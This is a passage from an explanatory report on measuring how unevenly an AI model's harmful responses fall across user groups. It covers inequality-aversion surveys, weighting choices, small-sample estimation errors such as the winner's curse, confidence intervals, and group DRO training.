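Neither organization chose its values with harm in mind. In their study of formaldehyde, Sheriff and Maguire nevertheless used aversion levels matching the Census Bureau's three values, so that their results could be compared with earlier work. They consider the useful range of values an open question.

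### Experiments on people's aversion to inequality

Researchers have also tried to measure how much inequality ordinary people will accept. For income, Sheriff and Maguire cite experiments that found an ε of around 0.25. For environmental harm, they knew of only one estimate, from a study by Cropper, Krupnick and Reich about a hypothetical cleanup programme. The study found a mean ε of 0.72 and a median of 2.8. A mean so far below the median suggests that some people gave very low answers, or even negative ones, which would imply a preference for inequality. When these figures are converted to a harm exponent, Model A scores better at the mean and Model B scores better at the median.

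Other estimates of aversion to environmental inequality depend heavily on the question asked. Venmans and Groom (2019) found an aversion of 3 for inequality between people alive at the same time. For inequality between generations, it was 2 if the future environment was degraded and 1.4 if it was in good condition. The answers also depended on whether the question described gains or losses and whether it concerned forests, air quality or soil. *Inequality aversion and the environment* reports that people are about as averse to environmental inequality as to income inequality. This is hard to reconcile with the much lower values that Sheriff and Maguire cite for income.

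Health economists have run the largest surveys. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes. One group could expect 74 years of healthy life and another 62. Programme A added seven years for the healthier group and three for the less healthy one. Programme B added three years for the healthier group and, over seven questions, a benefit that fell from eight years to two for the less healthy one. The question at which a person stopped choosing Programme B determined their ε.

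The median respondent stopped when Programme B offered the less healthy group between four and five years, and so would give up about 2.5 years of total benefit for a more equal result. This corresponds to an ε of 5.36. At that value, a small health gain for the less healthy group counts 2.6 times as much as the same gain for the healthier group.

About 8% of respondents maximized total health, 1% followed maximin and 73% fell between the two. Another 14% favoured levelling down, choosing Programme B even when it gave the healthier group less than Programme A did and the less healthy group no more. Some of these people may not have been paying attention. Among respondents whose answers could be classified, 20% of those who did badly on quality checks chose Programme B every time, compared with 5% of those who did best.

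The main results come from 472 people, because Robson and colleagues excluded those who misunderstood the task, rushed through it or gave inconsistent answers. The excluded people tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Reweighting by age, sex and education corrects for part of this, but a value from such a survey still represents people who found the questions easy better than it represents the public as a whole.

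Estimates also vary greatly between countries. *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2017) found a median ε of 10.95 among 244 people. The working-paper version, *Eliciting health inequality aversion*, converts its result to a weight of six to seven for the poorest fifth of the population relative to the richest. *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues) found a median of 12.12 among 1,290 Americans, with a weight of 6.7. According to the Dutch study, which also cites medians of 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia, differences in survey methods may explain some of the variation.

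Norway had a much lower median, at 3.52. Horn, Norheim and Barra, in *Inequality Aversion in Health*, gave each person two sets of questions that started from different amounts of inequality. If ε were a stable trait, each person's two sets of answers should have agreed, but in general they didn't. Horn and colleagues suggest that people may not have a constant aversion to either relative or absolute inequality. That would count against both the power mean and the Kolm–Pollak formula as descriptions of what people want.

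These differences would affect real decisions. In an example from the Dutch study, one policy raises a group's healthy life from 62 years to 63, and another raises an equally large group's from 74 to 76. The preferred policy changes at an ε of about 3.8, so helping the healthier group is preferred at the Norwegian median, which is lower, and helping the less healthy group is preferred at the Dutch median, which is higher.

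Most of these surveys asked about hypothetical choices. Gehrke and González Amador (2026), in *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, had 246 Mexican parents make a decision with real consequences. Each parent divided nine tokens between two of their own children in six scenarios, and one scenario, drawn at random, determined how many sessions of a course on AI each child could attend. Parents knew that one child had done better on a test, but not which one. In some scenarios, parents could achieve equal results only by giving up almost 90% of the total sessions their children could have had.

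Of the parents, 12.6% acted as maximin choosers and 10.6% as utilitarians, who maximized the total number of sessions. Even the utilitarians often picked the most equal division when several gave the same total. The other 76.8% were in between, with a median ε of 0.5. The middle half of this group ranged from about 0.2 to 2.1.

If the parents applied the same aversion to harm rates, with p equal to 1 + ε, at least 49% of them would prefer Model A and at least 32% would prefer Model B. The conversion is crude, and parents who can afford to keep two children in high school aren't typical of Mexico. But aversion varies too widely within this sample for any single p to represent everyone in it.

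### Why these values don't carry over to harm rates

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless you know how unequal the people in the question were. The table shows what some of these values imply when one person has twice as much as another.

| Evidence | What people have more or less of | ε | Weight of the person with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Income | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
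| Mexican parents (median of the middle group) | Course sessions | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Venmans and Groom (same generation) | Environmental quality | 3 | 8 |
| Dutch survey | Years of healthy life | 5.36 | 41 |
| U.S. survey | Years of healthy life | 12.12 | About 4,500 |

The Dutch respondents compared 74 years of healthy life with 62, a ratio of only 1.19, and their answers implied a weight of 2.6 for the worse-off group. None of them was asked about a group with half the healthy life of another. Model A's highest harm rate is 5 times its lowest, so an ε of 5.36 would make a point of harm in group 5 count about 5,600 times as much as one in group 1, far more than anyone in the survey agreed to.

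A tester could instead carry over the weight of 2.6, which gives a p of about 1.6 for groups 1 and 5. The same Dutch answers then favour Model A, whereas a p of 6.36 would favour Model B. Carrying over the American weight of 6.7 gives a p of about 2.2 and favours Model B. Borrowing the weights makes more sense because people actually expressed them, but it still assumes that a fivefold difference in harm is comparable to a 12-year difference in healthy life.

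Values of ε chosen for income may also be unsuitable for harm rates. An extra dollar is usually less useful to a rich person than to a poor one, so someone could choose a high ε for income without caring about inequality at all. The same reasoning doesn't apply to harmful responses, because wrong advice about a drug dose is just as dangerous to a person whose group usually gets good advice. A tester needs some other reason to give that person's injury less weight, such as the unfairness of unequal service or the extra damage when the same people are harmed repeatedly.

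The experiments do support the weaker conclusion that most people want neither a plain average nor pure maximin. That is a good reason to report results over a range of p, but the tester still has to use judgement to choose the range.

### Aversion that changes with the level of harm

All of this assumes that one value of p suits every level of harm. With a power mean, dividing every harm rate in Models A and B by ten leaves the switching point at 1.98. But some people might reasonably care either more or less about inequality when everyone is badly served.

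*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) develops a theory in which inequality aversion depends on society's overall welfare. Its main example is triage, the sorting of patients when medical resources are scarce. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but emergency guidelines often favour those most likely to survive. When floods cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, staff first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

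A simple rule that switches between maximizing the average and maximizing the minimum can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival are 10% and 50%, and the ventilator doubles the chance of whoever gets it. Giving it to the stronger patient raises the average chance to 55%, while giving it to the weaker one raises the lowest chance to 20%. Suppose the rule defines a crisis as welfare below 40%, and maximizes the average in a crisis and the minimum otherwise. If the hospital assumes there is a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, and welfare measured by the average is 55%, which is above the crisis threshold. If it assumes normal times, it helps the weaker patient, and welfare measured by the minimum is 20%, which is below the threshold.

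Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level the rule produces. In the simplest version, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum

so the minimum counts for more as welfare rises. The solution is

v = average / (1 + average − minimum)

which is 0.38 if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does. The stronger patient should therefore get it.

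With many patients, the answer depends on how severe the shortage is. With the same survival chances and enough ventilators for 60% of patients, the formula favours treating the weakest first if they make up less than 20% of all patients, and the strongest first if they make up more. That threshold falls as ventilators become scarcer.

The theory also allows the opposite pattern, in which the worst-off get more priority in bad times. For example, during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. Someone might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and one earning $25,000, because the second option leaves one person close to poverty. They might prefer the unequal option if all the incomes doubled. No power mean can represent both preferences, because doubling every income never changes how it ranks the options.

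The Kolm–Pollak formula follows this second pattern for harm rates. With k at 0.18 per percentage point, a point of harm in Model A's group 5 counts 4.2 times as much as a point in group 1. If every rate were a tenth as high, it would count only 1.15 times as much. A tester who wanted the triage pattern would need something like the rule Echenique and colleagues propose.

The theory describes both patterns but doesn't show which is right for AI models. The case for triage depends on scarcity, since the hospital can't help everyone. Someone choosing between two finished chatbots isn't rationing anything, so the argument seems weak there. It is stronger for a developer who has time to fix only some of a model's failures.

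### Equal or population weights

The running example gives each group a weight of one-fifth. Suppose instead that groups 1 to 5 contain 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2% of users, that everyone uses the model equally often, and that the tester weights each group by its size. Model A's average harm rate falls from 4% to 2.44%, because the group it serves badly is very small. At p = 2, its equivalent harm rate falls from 5.02% to 2.71%. Model B stays at 5%, and the p at which the models' ranking reverses rises from 1.98 to about 5.6.

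Equal weights favour people in small groups more than they appear to, because a one-point change in the harm rate affects 20 times as many people in group 1 as in group 5. At p = 2 with equal weights, preventing one harmful response in group 5 counts 100 times as much as preventing one in group 1, with a factor of 5 coming from the exponent and 20 from the group sizes. Even at p = 1, which sounds neutral, it counts 20 times as much. With population weights, it counts 5 times as much at p = 2 and the same at p = 1.

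The thought experiment behind the equivalent harm rate supports population weights, because someone equally likely to be any user is 20 times as likely to be in group 1 as in group 5. The argument for equal weights is that a fairness rating should check whether a model serves each kind of person well, and that people in a small group have as strong a claim to safe answers as people in a large one. Usage can also be a misleading measure of group size. If a model serves speakers of one language badly, many of them will stop using it, and weights based on usage would then understate the problem.

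A tester can report both switching points. Someone with a p below 1.98 prefers Model A under either weighting scheme, and someone with a p above 5.6 prefers Model B under either. The choice of weights changes which model is preferred only when p is between these values.

As p grows, the weights gradually lose their effect because the formula raises each one to the power 1/p. With population weights, Model A's equivalent harm rate is 6.8% at p = 10 and 9.6% at p = 100, and it approaches 10% in the worst-off limit, where a group of any size can determine the score. Size still matters at finite values of p. Group 5's harm rate under Model A is twice Model B's, so when the group is small, halving its share of users raises the switching point by roughly one. If group 5 contained only 0.01% of users, Model B would score better only above a p of about 13.

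### Splitting and merging groups

With equal weights, a tester can change a model's score just by redrawing the groups. The table shows Model A's score at p = 2 under different groupings. When a group is split, both halves keep its harm rate. Merging groups 4 and 5 gives a combined rate of 4.4%, since group 4 is four times as large as group 5.

| Change to Model A's groups | Score with equal weights | Score with population weights | Worst-group rate |
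|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02% | 2.71% | 10% |
| Split group 1 in two | 4.65% | 2.71% | 10% |
| Split group 5 in two | 6.14% | 2.71% | 10% |
| Merge groups 1 and 2 | 5.52% | 2.71% | 10% |
| Merge groups 4 and 5 | 3.01% | 2.56% | 4.4% |

Splitting group 1 in two puts Model A ahead of Model B under equal weights, although nobody's harm rate has changed. A developer could do this by listing two dialects of a well-served language separately. With population weights, the split has no effect because each half gets half of the group's weight. Yeo proves this property for Atkinson's formula, and the same reasoning applies to harm.

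A tester using population weights can still hide badly served people by merging them into a larger group. With these weights and p above 1, merging groups with different harm rates always lowers the score, and splitting a group into parts with different rates always raises it. With equal weights, either change can raise or lower the score.

Using two exponents can account for inequality within groups without changing the number of groups. Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, propose this for incomes. They think inequality between groups, such as ethnic groups, is often especially unfair, but they don't want to ignore inequality within each group. They first calculate an equivalent income for each group, then combine these incomes using a higher aversion to inequality than in the first step. They count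 every group equally and suggest rescaling groups of different sizes to a common size.

The same method works for harm rates, with one exponent inside groups and another, at least as high, between them. In the version of Model B where half of every group has a harm rate of 1% and half has 9%, an exponent of 1.5 inside groups gives a score of 5.8%, compared with 5% at an exponent of 1 and 6.4% at 2. The exponent between groups makes no difference here because all five groups have the same equivalent rate.

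## Estimating the score from limited data

The harm rates of Models A, B and C are exact, but a real tester has to estimate each rate from a limited number of responses. Suppose a model has a true harm rate of 5% for each of 20 groups, and the tester collects 200 responses per group. The tester should expect about 10 harmful responses per group, but by chance some groups will have 7 and others 14. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 8.1% on average. The rating would then show one group as badly served, even though all 20 have the same true rate.

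The highest measured harm rate tends to overstate the worst-off group's true rate. With limited data, some group's measured rate is nearly always too high by chance, and taking the maximum tends to select that group. Groups with unusually low measured rates don't offset this error, because they don't set the maximum. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after bidders who win an auction because they overestimated the prize's value.

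The table gives the average highest measured rate when every group's true rate is 5%.

| Number of groups | 200 responses per group | 1,000 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

With 25 times as many responses, the error shrinks to about a fifth. The error grows slowly with the number of groups and is much smaller at moderate values of the harm exponent p, because the formula then uses every group and much of the random variation averages out. With 20 groups and 200 responses each, the equivalent harm rate is about 5.2% at p = 2 and 5.6% at p = 4.

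No formula completely removes the error in the worst-off limit. van Hasselt (2013) explains in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that, for most distributions of practical interest, no estimator of the true maximum is right on average in every case. A sensible estimate changes smoothly with the data, but the true maximum bends sharply where one group overtakes another, and a tester can't locate that bend without already knowing which group is worst.

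### Who loses from the error

The error is largest when the groups are equal, so it penalizes fair models. With 200 responses per group, Model B's highest measured rate will average 6.8% instead of 5%. Model A's will average almost exactly 10%, because group 5's rate is so far above the others that chance rarely changes which group has the highest rate. Model B's true advantage of 5 points therefore appears to be 3.2 points.

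The error also makes the score worse when a tester examines more groups. Suppose a tester can collect 4,000 responses and every group's true rate is 5%. The highest measured rate will average 5.9% if the tester divides the responses evenly among five groups, and 8.1% if the tester divides them among 20. This gives a developer who wants a good score another reason to prefer a few broad groups.

Small groups are the most likely to be identified as the worst off. Suppose ten groups have 2,000 responses each, another ten have 50 each, and all 20 have a true harm rate of 5%. One of the small groups will have the highest measured rate about 99% of the time.

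Even when one group really is worse off, the tester may name the wrong one. Suppose 19 groups have a true rate of 5% and one has 8%, with 200 responses each. The highest measured rate averages 8.9%, but it belongs to the 8% group only 48% of the time. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two errors in experiments where a company picks the best of several treatments, and the same distinction applies to picking the worst of several groups. Here the measured rate is on average 0.9 points above the true highest rate, but 2.4 points above the true rate of the group the tester names. The smaller error matters to a tester who only wants to know how bad the worst rate is, and the larger one matters to a developer about to spend money on the named group.

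### Minimum sample sizes

The simplest remedy is to leave out groups with too little data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, requires 100 records per group, plus at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases for error rates. Such a minimum is hard to meet when harm is rare, since a group with a 5% harm rate needs about 600 responses to produce 30 harmful ones.

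The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings to see whether the audit's verdicts changed. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts in which the threshold lay within the margin of sampling error, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. So a verdict that more data could overturn can also depend on technical details as small as these settings.

Counting records can overstate how much information a tester has. In one dataset, a group's 31 hospital readmissions came from only 24 patients. A tester who collects ten responses to each of 20 prompts has 200 responses, but they provide much less information than 200 independent ones if the prompt largely determines the outcome. With a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, they provide about as much information as 36 independent responses.

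A fixed minimum group size also ignores how large a difference the tester wants to detect. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be before any result could count as evidence of unfair treatment. If 30% of the population gets a bad outcome, a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes to provide such evidence. If 90% does, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them get a bad outcome.

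Ferrara and colleagues compared this approach with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. They split COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, into training and test data in 20 ways. For one small group, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence of it. In census income data, their test detected a gap in a large group that the threshold did not flag.

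A minimum group size removes small groups from the rating, and those may be the groups that most need attention. One alternative is to give small groups less weight, as Kearns and colleagues did by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If the largest permitted weighted gap is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population cannot fail the test, even if the model is wrong about every member.

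### Correcting the spread between groups

A tester who wants to know how much harm rates vary, and not which group is worst, can remove most of the error. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of disparity, including the gap, the ratio and the variance, and found that all of them exaggerate differences between groups. For the variance, they could say by how much:

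expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

For a group with measured rate h and n responses, the sampling variance is about h·(1 − h)/n. The tester calculates this for each group, averages the results and subtracts the average from the measured variance between groups. If the result is negative, the tester reports zero. In the example with 20 equal groups, the measured standard deviation would be about 1.5 points, and the correction would remove nearly all of it.

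Putting a margin of error on the corrected figure is harder. Analysts often use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data to see how much the result varies. But each new sample adds random variation to that already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups, they checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

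| Groups' true performance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 99% to 100% |
| Unequal | 10% to 15% | 60% to 68% | 93% to 95% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities, but the double-corrected ones included zero. A real disparity could still easily have gone undetected, because the oldest group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

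The same idea works for the equivalent harm rate at p = 2, which depends only on the average and the standard deviation. If x of a group's n responses are harmful, the tester replaces the squared rate in the formula with

x·(x − 1) / (n·(n − 1))

On average, the share of pairs of responses in which both are harmful equals the square of the true rate. Taking the square root at the end introduces a small error, but using this share removes most of the exaggeration.

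### Partial pooling

Partial pooling adjusts each group's rate instead of the overall spread. The tester moves every measured rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group has less data:

pooled rate = w · measured rate + (1 − w) · average rate

w = true variance between groups / (true variance + sampling variance)

Suppose the average rate is 5% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a group has 5 harmful responses out of 50, its measured rate is 10%, but the weight on that rate, w, is 0.30, so the pooled rate is 6.5%. With 100 harmful responses out of 1,000, the measured rate is still 10%, but w is 0.89 and the pooled rate is 9.5%.

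Pooling usually reduces the average error across groups, and it prevents a few unlucky responses from putting a small group at the top of the list. But if the small group's true rate is 10%, the tester will report about 6.5% on average and hide much of the harm. This is a serious drawback for a rating meant to protect the worst-off group. The tester can reduce the risk by pooling towards similar groups, such as other dialects of the same language, and should also publish the unpooled rate and the sample size.

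Unlabelled data can also help. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a method that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones (100 and 20,000 in one simulation). When the model's predictions were random, the unlabelled cases gave no meaningful gain on several measures, but they didn't bias the results. Chatbot testers often have this mix of data, with a few responses that native speakers have checked and thousands that they haven't.

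### Choosing on one sample, measuring on another

The tester can divide the responses in half, using one half to choose the worst group and the other to measure its harm rate, so the same chance results don't affect both steps. If all 20 groups have a true rate of 5%, the measured rate will then be 5% on average.

On average, this method never overstates the true highest rate, but it often understates it because the tester may choose the wrong group. In the example with one group at 8% and 19 at 5%, a tester who uses 100 responses per group to choose will pick the 8% group 31% of the time, so the measured rate will average 5.9%. That is 2.1 percentage points too low, while the ordinary method was 0.9 points too high. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this error.

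van Hasselt proves that splitting the data can produce a larger error than it prevents. He cites a case in which researchers tuned a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. The best setting appeared to have an error of 41.7%, and a split-sample method gave 54.2%. For someone choosing the best algorithm, being too pessimistic is often the safer mistake. For someone measuring harm to the worst-off group, the same method errs in the dangerous direction, by making the model look safer than it is.

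Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations. Splitting the data worked best when the options were nearly equal, but the uncorrected figure worked best when they were far apart. A tester seldom knows in advance which case applies.

### Intervals for every group at once

A 95% confidence interval for one group misses the true rate about one time in 20, so with 20 groups the tester should expect about one miss. Simultaneous intervals are widened so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain their true rates. The simplest method divides the 5% chance of error equally among the groups, so each of the 20 becomes a 99.75% interval. For a harm rate of 5% and 200 responses per group, this increases the margin of error from 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 3.0 points again would take about 480 responses per group.

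Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants to claim. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly certifying a group as well served is worse than wrongly flagging a problem. They therefore use simultaneous intervals for certificates and a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, for flags. A tester who sets this rate at 10% accepts that about a tenth of the flagged groups will be false alarms. The tester ranks the m groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the group had no problem. The tester then finds the last group whose p-value is at most 0.10 times its rank divided by m, and flags that group and all those ranked before it.

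Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that does both jobs several orders of magnitude faster by reweighting the existing observations instead of drawing thousands of new samples. On COMPAS, their method flagged African-American men under 25, whom the algorithm was unusually likely to label as future reoffenders.

The rule for certificates is less convincing. It certifies a model as fair if the data are compatible with no disparity. With 20 responses per group, the intervals would be so wide that almost any model would pass. A certificate should instead require evidence that the disparity is small.

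### How many responses are enough?

Cousins gives a general answer in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. For g groups with m independent responses each, the error in the equivalent harm rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( ln(2g/δ) / (2m) )

The proof starts with a standard bound on the difference between one group's measured rate and its true rate. Dividing δ among the groups makes the bound hold for all of them at once. When p is at least 1, the error in a power mean can't exceed the largest error in any group's rate, so the same bound covers the average, the worst-off limit and every power mean in between.

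For five groups, 95% confidence and a margin of 2 points, g is 5, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives

m = ln(200) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 6,600

With five groups, the tester needs about 6,600 responses per group, or 33,000 in total. With 20 groups, the tester needs only about 8,400 per group, but 167,000 in total. Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of responses needed in each case.

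These numbers are high because the formula allows for harm rates near 50%, where chance has the most effect. Cousins also gives a version that accounts for the actual variation. It requires about 1,430 responses per group if no group's rate is above 5%, and about 2,560 if the highest rate is 10%, as under Model A. Neither version covers errors by the judge, and collecting more responses doesn't reduce them.

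A harm rate isn't enough when harms vary in size, as financial losses do. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, developed guarantees for such cases that don't assume any particular distribution. They calculate upper and lower limits for the whole distribution of losses, then find the worst value an inequality measure could take for any distribution within those limits.

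In one experiment, a model that detects toxic comments was tuned using 100 comments for each of four groups (Black women, white women, Black men and white men). The measured average loss was 0.204, but the guaranteed upper limit on the true average was 0.327. With 200 comments per group, the limit fell to 0.306. Older methods gave higher limits of 0.345 and 0.368 with 100 comments per group.

Another experiment used the Atkinson index, with ε at 0.5, to choose between film recommendation systems. With 2,000 samples, the system with the better guarantee on the index also had a more even distribution of losses, especially in the middle. Deng and colleagues apply the income form of the index to losses, which makes the index most sensitive to the users with the smallest losses. Their method would work equally well with the corrected formula, because it requires only limits on the distribution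 and a curve that always rises or always falls.

### Measured rates of zero

A group with a true harm rate of 5% has a 7.7% chance of producing no harmful responses in a sample of 50. If a tester measures 20 such groups, there is about an 80% chance that at least one has a measured rate of zero. The uncorrected Atkinson index would then equal 1 for every ε of 1 or more, even though all the groups have the same true harm rate. A single zero can have the same effect when the index is applied to a benefit. Gowaikar and colleagues' index reached its maximum because one user had zero accuracy.

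Even when no group's rate is zero, a benefit-based score can be very hard to estimate at ε = 1, where the equivalent is the geometric mean. Suppose a model gives good answers to everyone in one group but to only 1% of people in another. The geometric mean of the two rates is 10%. A tester with 100 responses from the second group has a 37% chance of finding no good answers and reporting 0% instead. Cousins proves that if the groups can have any weights, no fixed sample size is enough for every case.

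With the corrected formula for harms, a measured harm rate of zero adds nothing to the sum, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe for that group. After 50 harmless responses, the true harm rate could still be as high as 5.8% with 95% confidence, and after 200 it could be as high as 1.5%. The common formula for a margin of error, which multiplies √(h·(1 − h)/n) by a constant, gives a margin of zero when h is zero, so a single harmless response would be enough to make a group look perfectly safe. The method that Ferrara and colleagues use for small groups avoids this by adding one imaginary harmful response and one imaginary harmless one, so 0 out of 50 becomes 1 out of 52, or 1.9%.

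### Intersecting groups

A model can treat Black people and women reasonably well on average but serve Black women badly. To detect this, the tester has to measure combinations of characteristics, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the data. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups, not counting age.

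Testing 2,592 groups with 200 responses each would take 518,400 responses. Even then, if every group's true harm rate were 5%, the highest measured rate would average about 11.2%. Under Cousins's general formula, guaranteeing a margin of 2 points would take about 37 million responses. Existing datasets are far too small. Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the census data contained only one person.

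Unlike someone who relies on census records, a chatbot tester can collect more data by writing more prompts. But the tester still needs realistic prompts for each combination and people to judge the responses.

Testers sometimes use an algorithm to search the combinations for the one with the most harm. This makes the winner's curse worse because the search may cover thousands of groups before reporting one. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes the same problem in medical trials, where researchers look for patients whom a treatment harms. An ordinary confidence interval for a subgroup found this way is wrong too often because it doesn't account for the search. The tester should treat the finding as tentative and collect new responses to check it.

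### When nobody can identify the worst-off group

A tester who can't name the worst-off group can still narrow the candidates. The tester takes the simultaneous intervals, finds the highest lower limit, and lists every group whose upper limit is at least that high. The list contains the true worst-off group with at least 95% confidence. With 400 responses per group and measured rates equal to the true ones, Model A's list contains only group 5, while Model B's contains all five groups.

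It is also possible to limit the worst rate without knowing whose it is. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two scores of this kind for accuracy. Translated into harm rates, they support these claims:

- No group's harm rate is above U, where U is the highest of the groups' upper limits.
- At least one group's harm rate is L or more, where L is the highest of the lower limits.

U needs no adjustment for the number of groups. It can be too low only if the upper limit for the true worst-off group is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time with one-sided 95% limits. L needs an adjustment because any group's lower limit could be misleadingly high.

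These limits can be enough to compare two models. With 1,000 responses per group, and again assuming the measured rates equal the true ones, U is 6.1% for Model B and L is 7.8% for Model A. The tester can conclude that Model B's worst-off group does better than Model A's, even without knowing which group is worst off under Model B. With 200 responses per group, U for Model B is 7.5% and L for Model A is 5.1%, so the tester can't draw that conclusion.

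Judging a developer by L gives them a reason not to look for problems, because L tends to be lower when there is less data. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this worry on 18 datasets and found that their version of L usually improved as they added data. But the extra data also made the models more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how L would change if someone tested a finished model more thoroughly.

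Judging a developer by U gives it a reason to test more. If one of Model B's groups had only 50 responses, U would rise from 6.1% to about 10%, and the developer could lower it again by collecting more responses for that group. Dropping the group from the test could also lower U, so the tester should finalize the list of groups before anyone sees the results.

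## What happens when models are trained to help the worst-off group

A rating that depends on the worst-off group gives developers a reason to train their models to help that group. Such training often helps that group a great deal. The harm to everyone else has ranged from almost none to a serious loss of the model's other abilities, and some of the reported gains were no larger than chance would produce.

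### How the training works

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, or error, on the training examples. A group with few examples barely affects the average, so the model can do well overall while failing that group. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest group loss instead. It looks for the model with the lowest value of

max over q of (q₁·L₁ + … + qₙ·Lₙ)

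where L₁ to Lₙ are the groups' losses and q₁ to qₙ are weights that add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so this is the worst-off limit applied to training.

The developer alternates between two steps. The first raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and the second adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. A common rule for the first step multiplies each group's weight by e^(η·L), where L is the group's loss and η sets the step size, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose Model A's harm rates, in percent, serve as the losses and η is 0.1. Group 5's weight rises from 20% to 35% after one round, and to 53% after two if the rates haven't changed. If group 5's loss then falls below another group's, the other group's weight starts to grow faster.

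A softer version of group DRO minimizes a power mean of the group losses. A group with loss L then influences the model in proportion to L^(p−1), the same weighting as in the equivalent harm rate, so the method approaches group DRO as p grows.

### Results before chatbots

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three tasks with a misleading clue that works for most examples. In one task, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land, so a model could classify most photos correctly from the background alone. The other two tasks were recognizing hair colour, where blond men were rare, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

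| Task | Worst-group error, ordinary training | Worst-group error, group DRO | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 40.0% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Hair colour | 58.9% | 11.7% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 34.3% | 22.3% | 17.5% | 18.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose far more than average accuracy fell, but the average error on birds still more than doubled. Sagawa and colleagues report the drop in average accuracy as 1 to 3 points because they compare group DRO with ordinary training that also stopped early.

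Group DRO needed a safeguard against memorizing the training data. Stopping early worked on all three tasks, and a strong penalty on large model weights worked on the two image tasks. Without either, group DRO had the same 58.9% worst-group error on hair colour as ordinary training. The model had memorized the training photos, so group DRO had no loss left to reduce in any group. The errors appeared only on new photos, so a developer who checked the worst group only on the training data would have missed them.

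Martinez et al. (2020) and Diana et al. (2021) pursued the same goal under the name minimax group fairness. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) describes one version as a search for the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest worst-group risk. A model is Pareto-efficient if no group's risk can be lowered without raising another's. Without this condition, minimizing the worst group's risk can leave other groups with more risk than necessary.

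*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of helping the worst-off group to language models. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the response they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The paper proved that a single reward model falls short for groups with distinctive preferences, and the paper's lower limit on this shortfall is higher for smaller groups. In a demonstration where the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text, the trained model wrote very positive text but did not make it concise.

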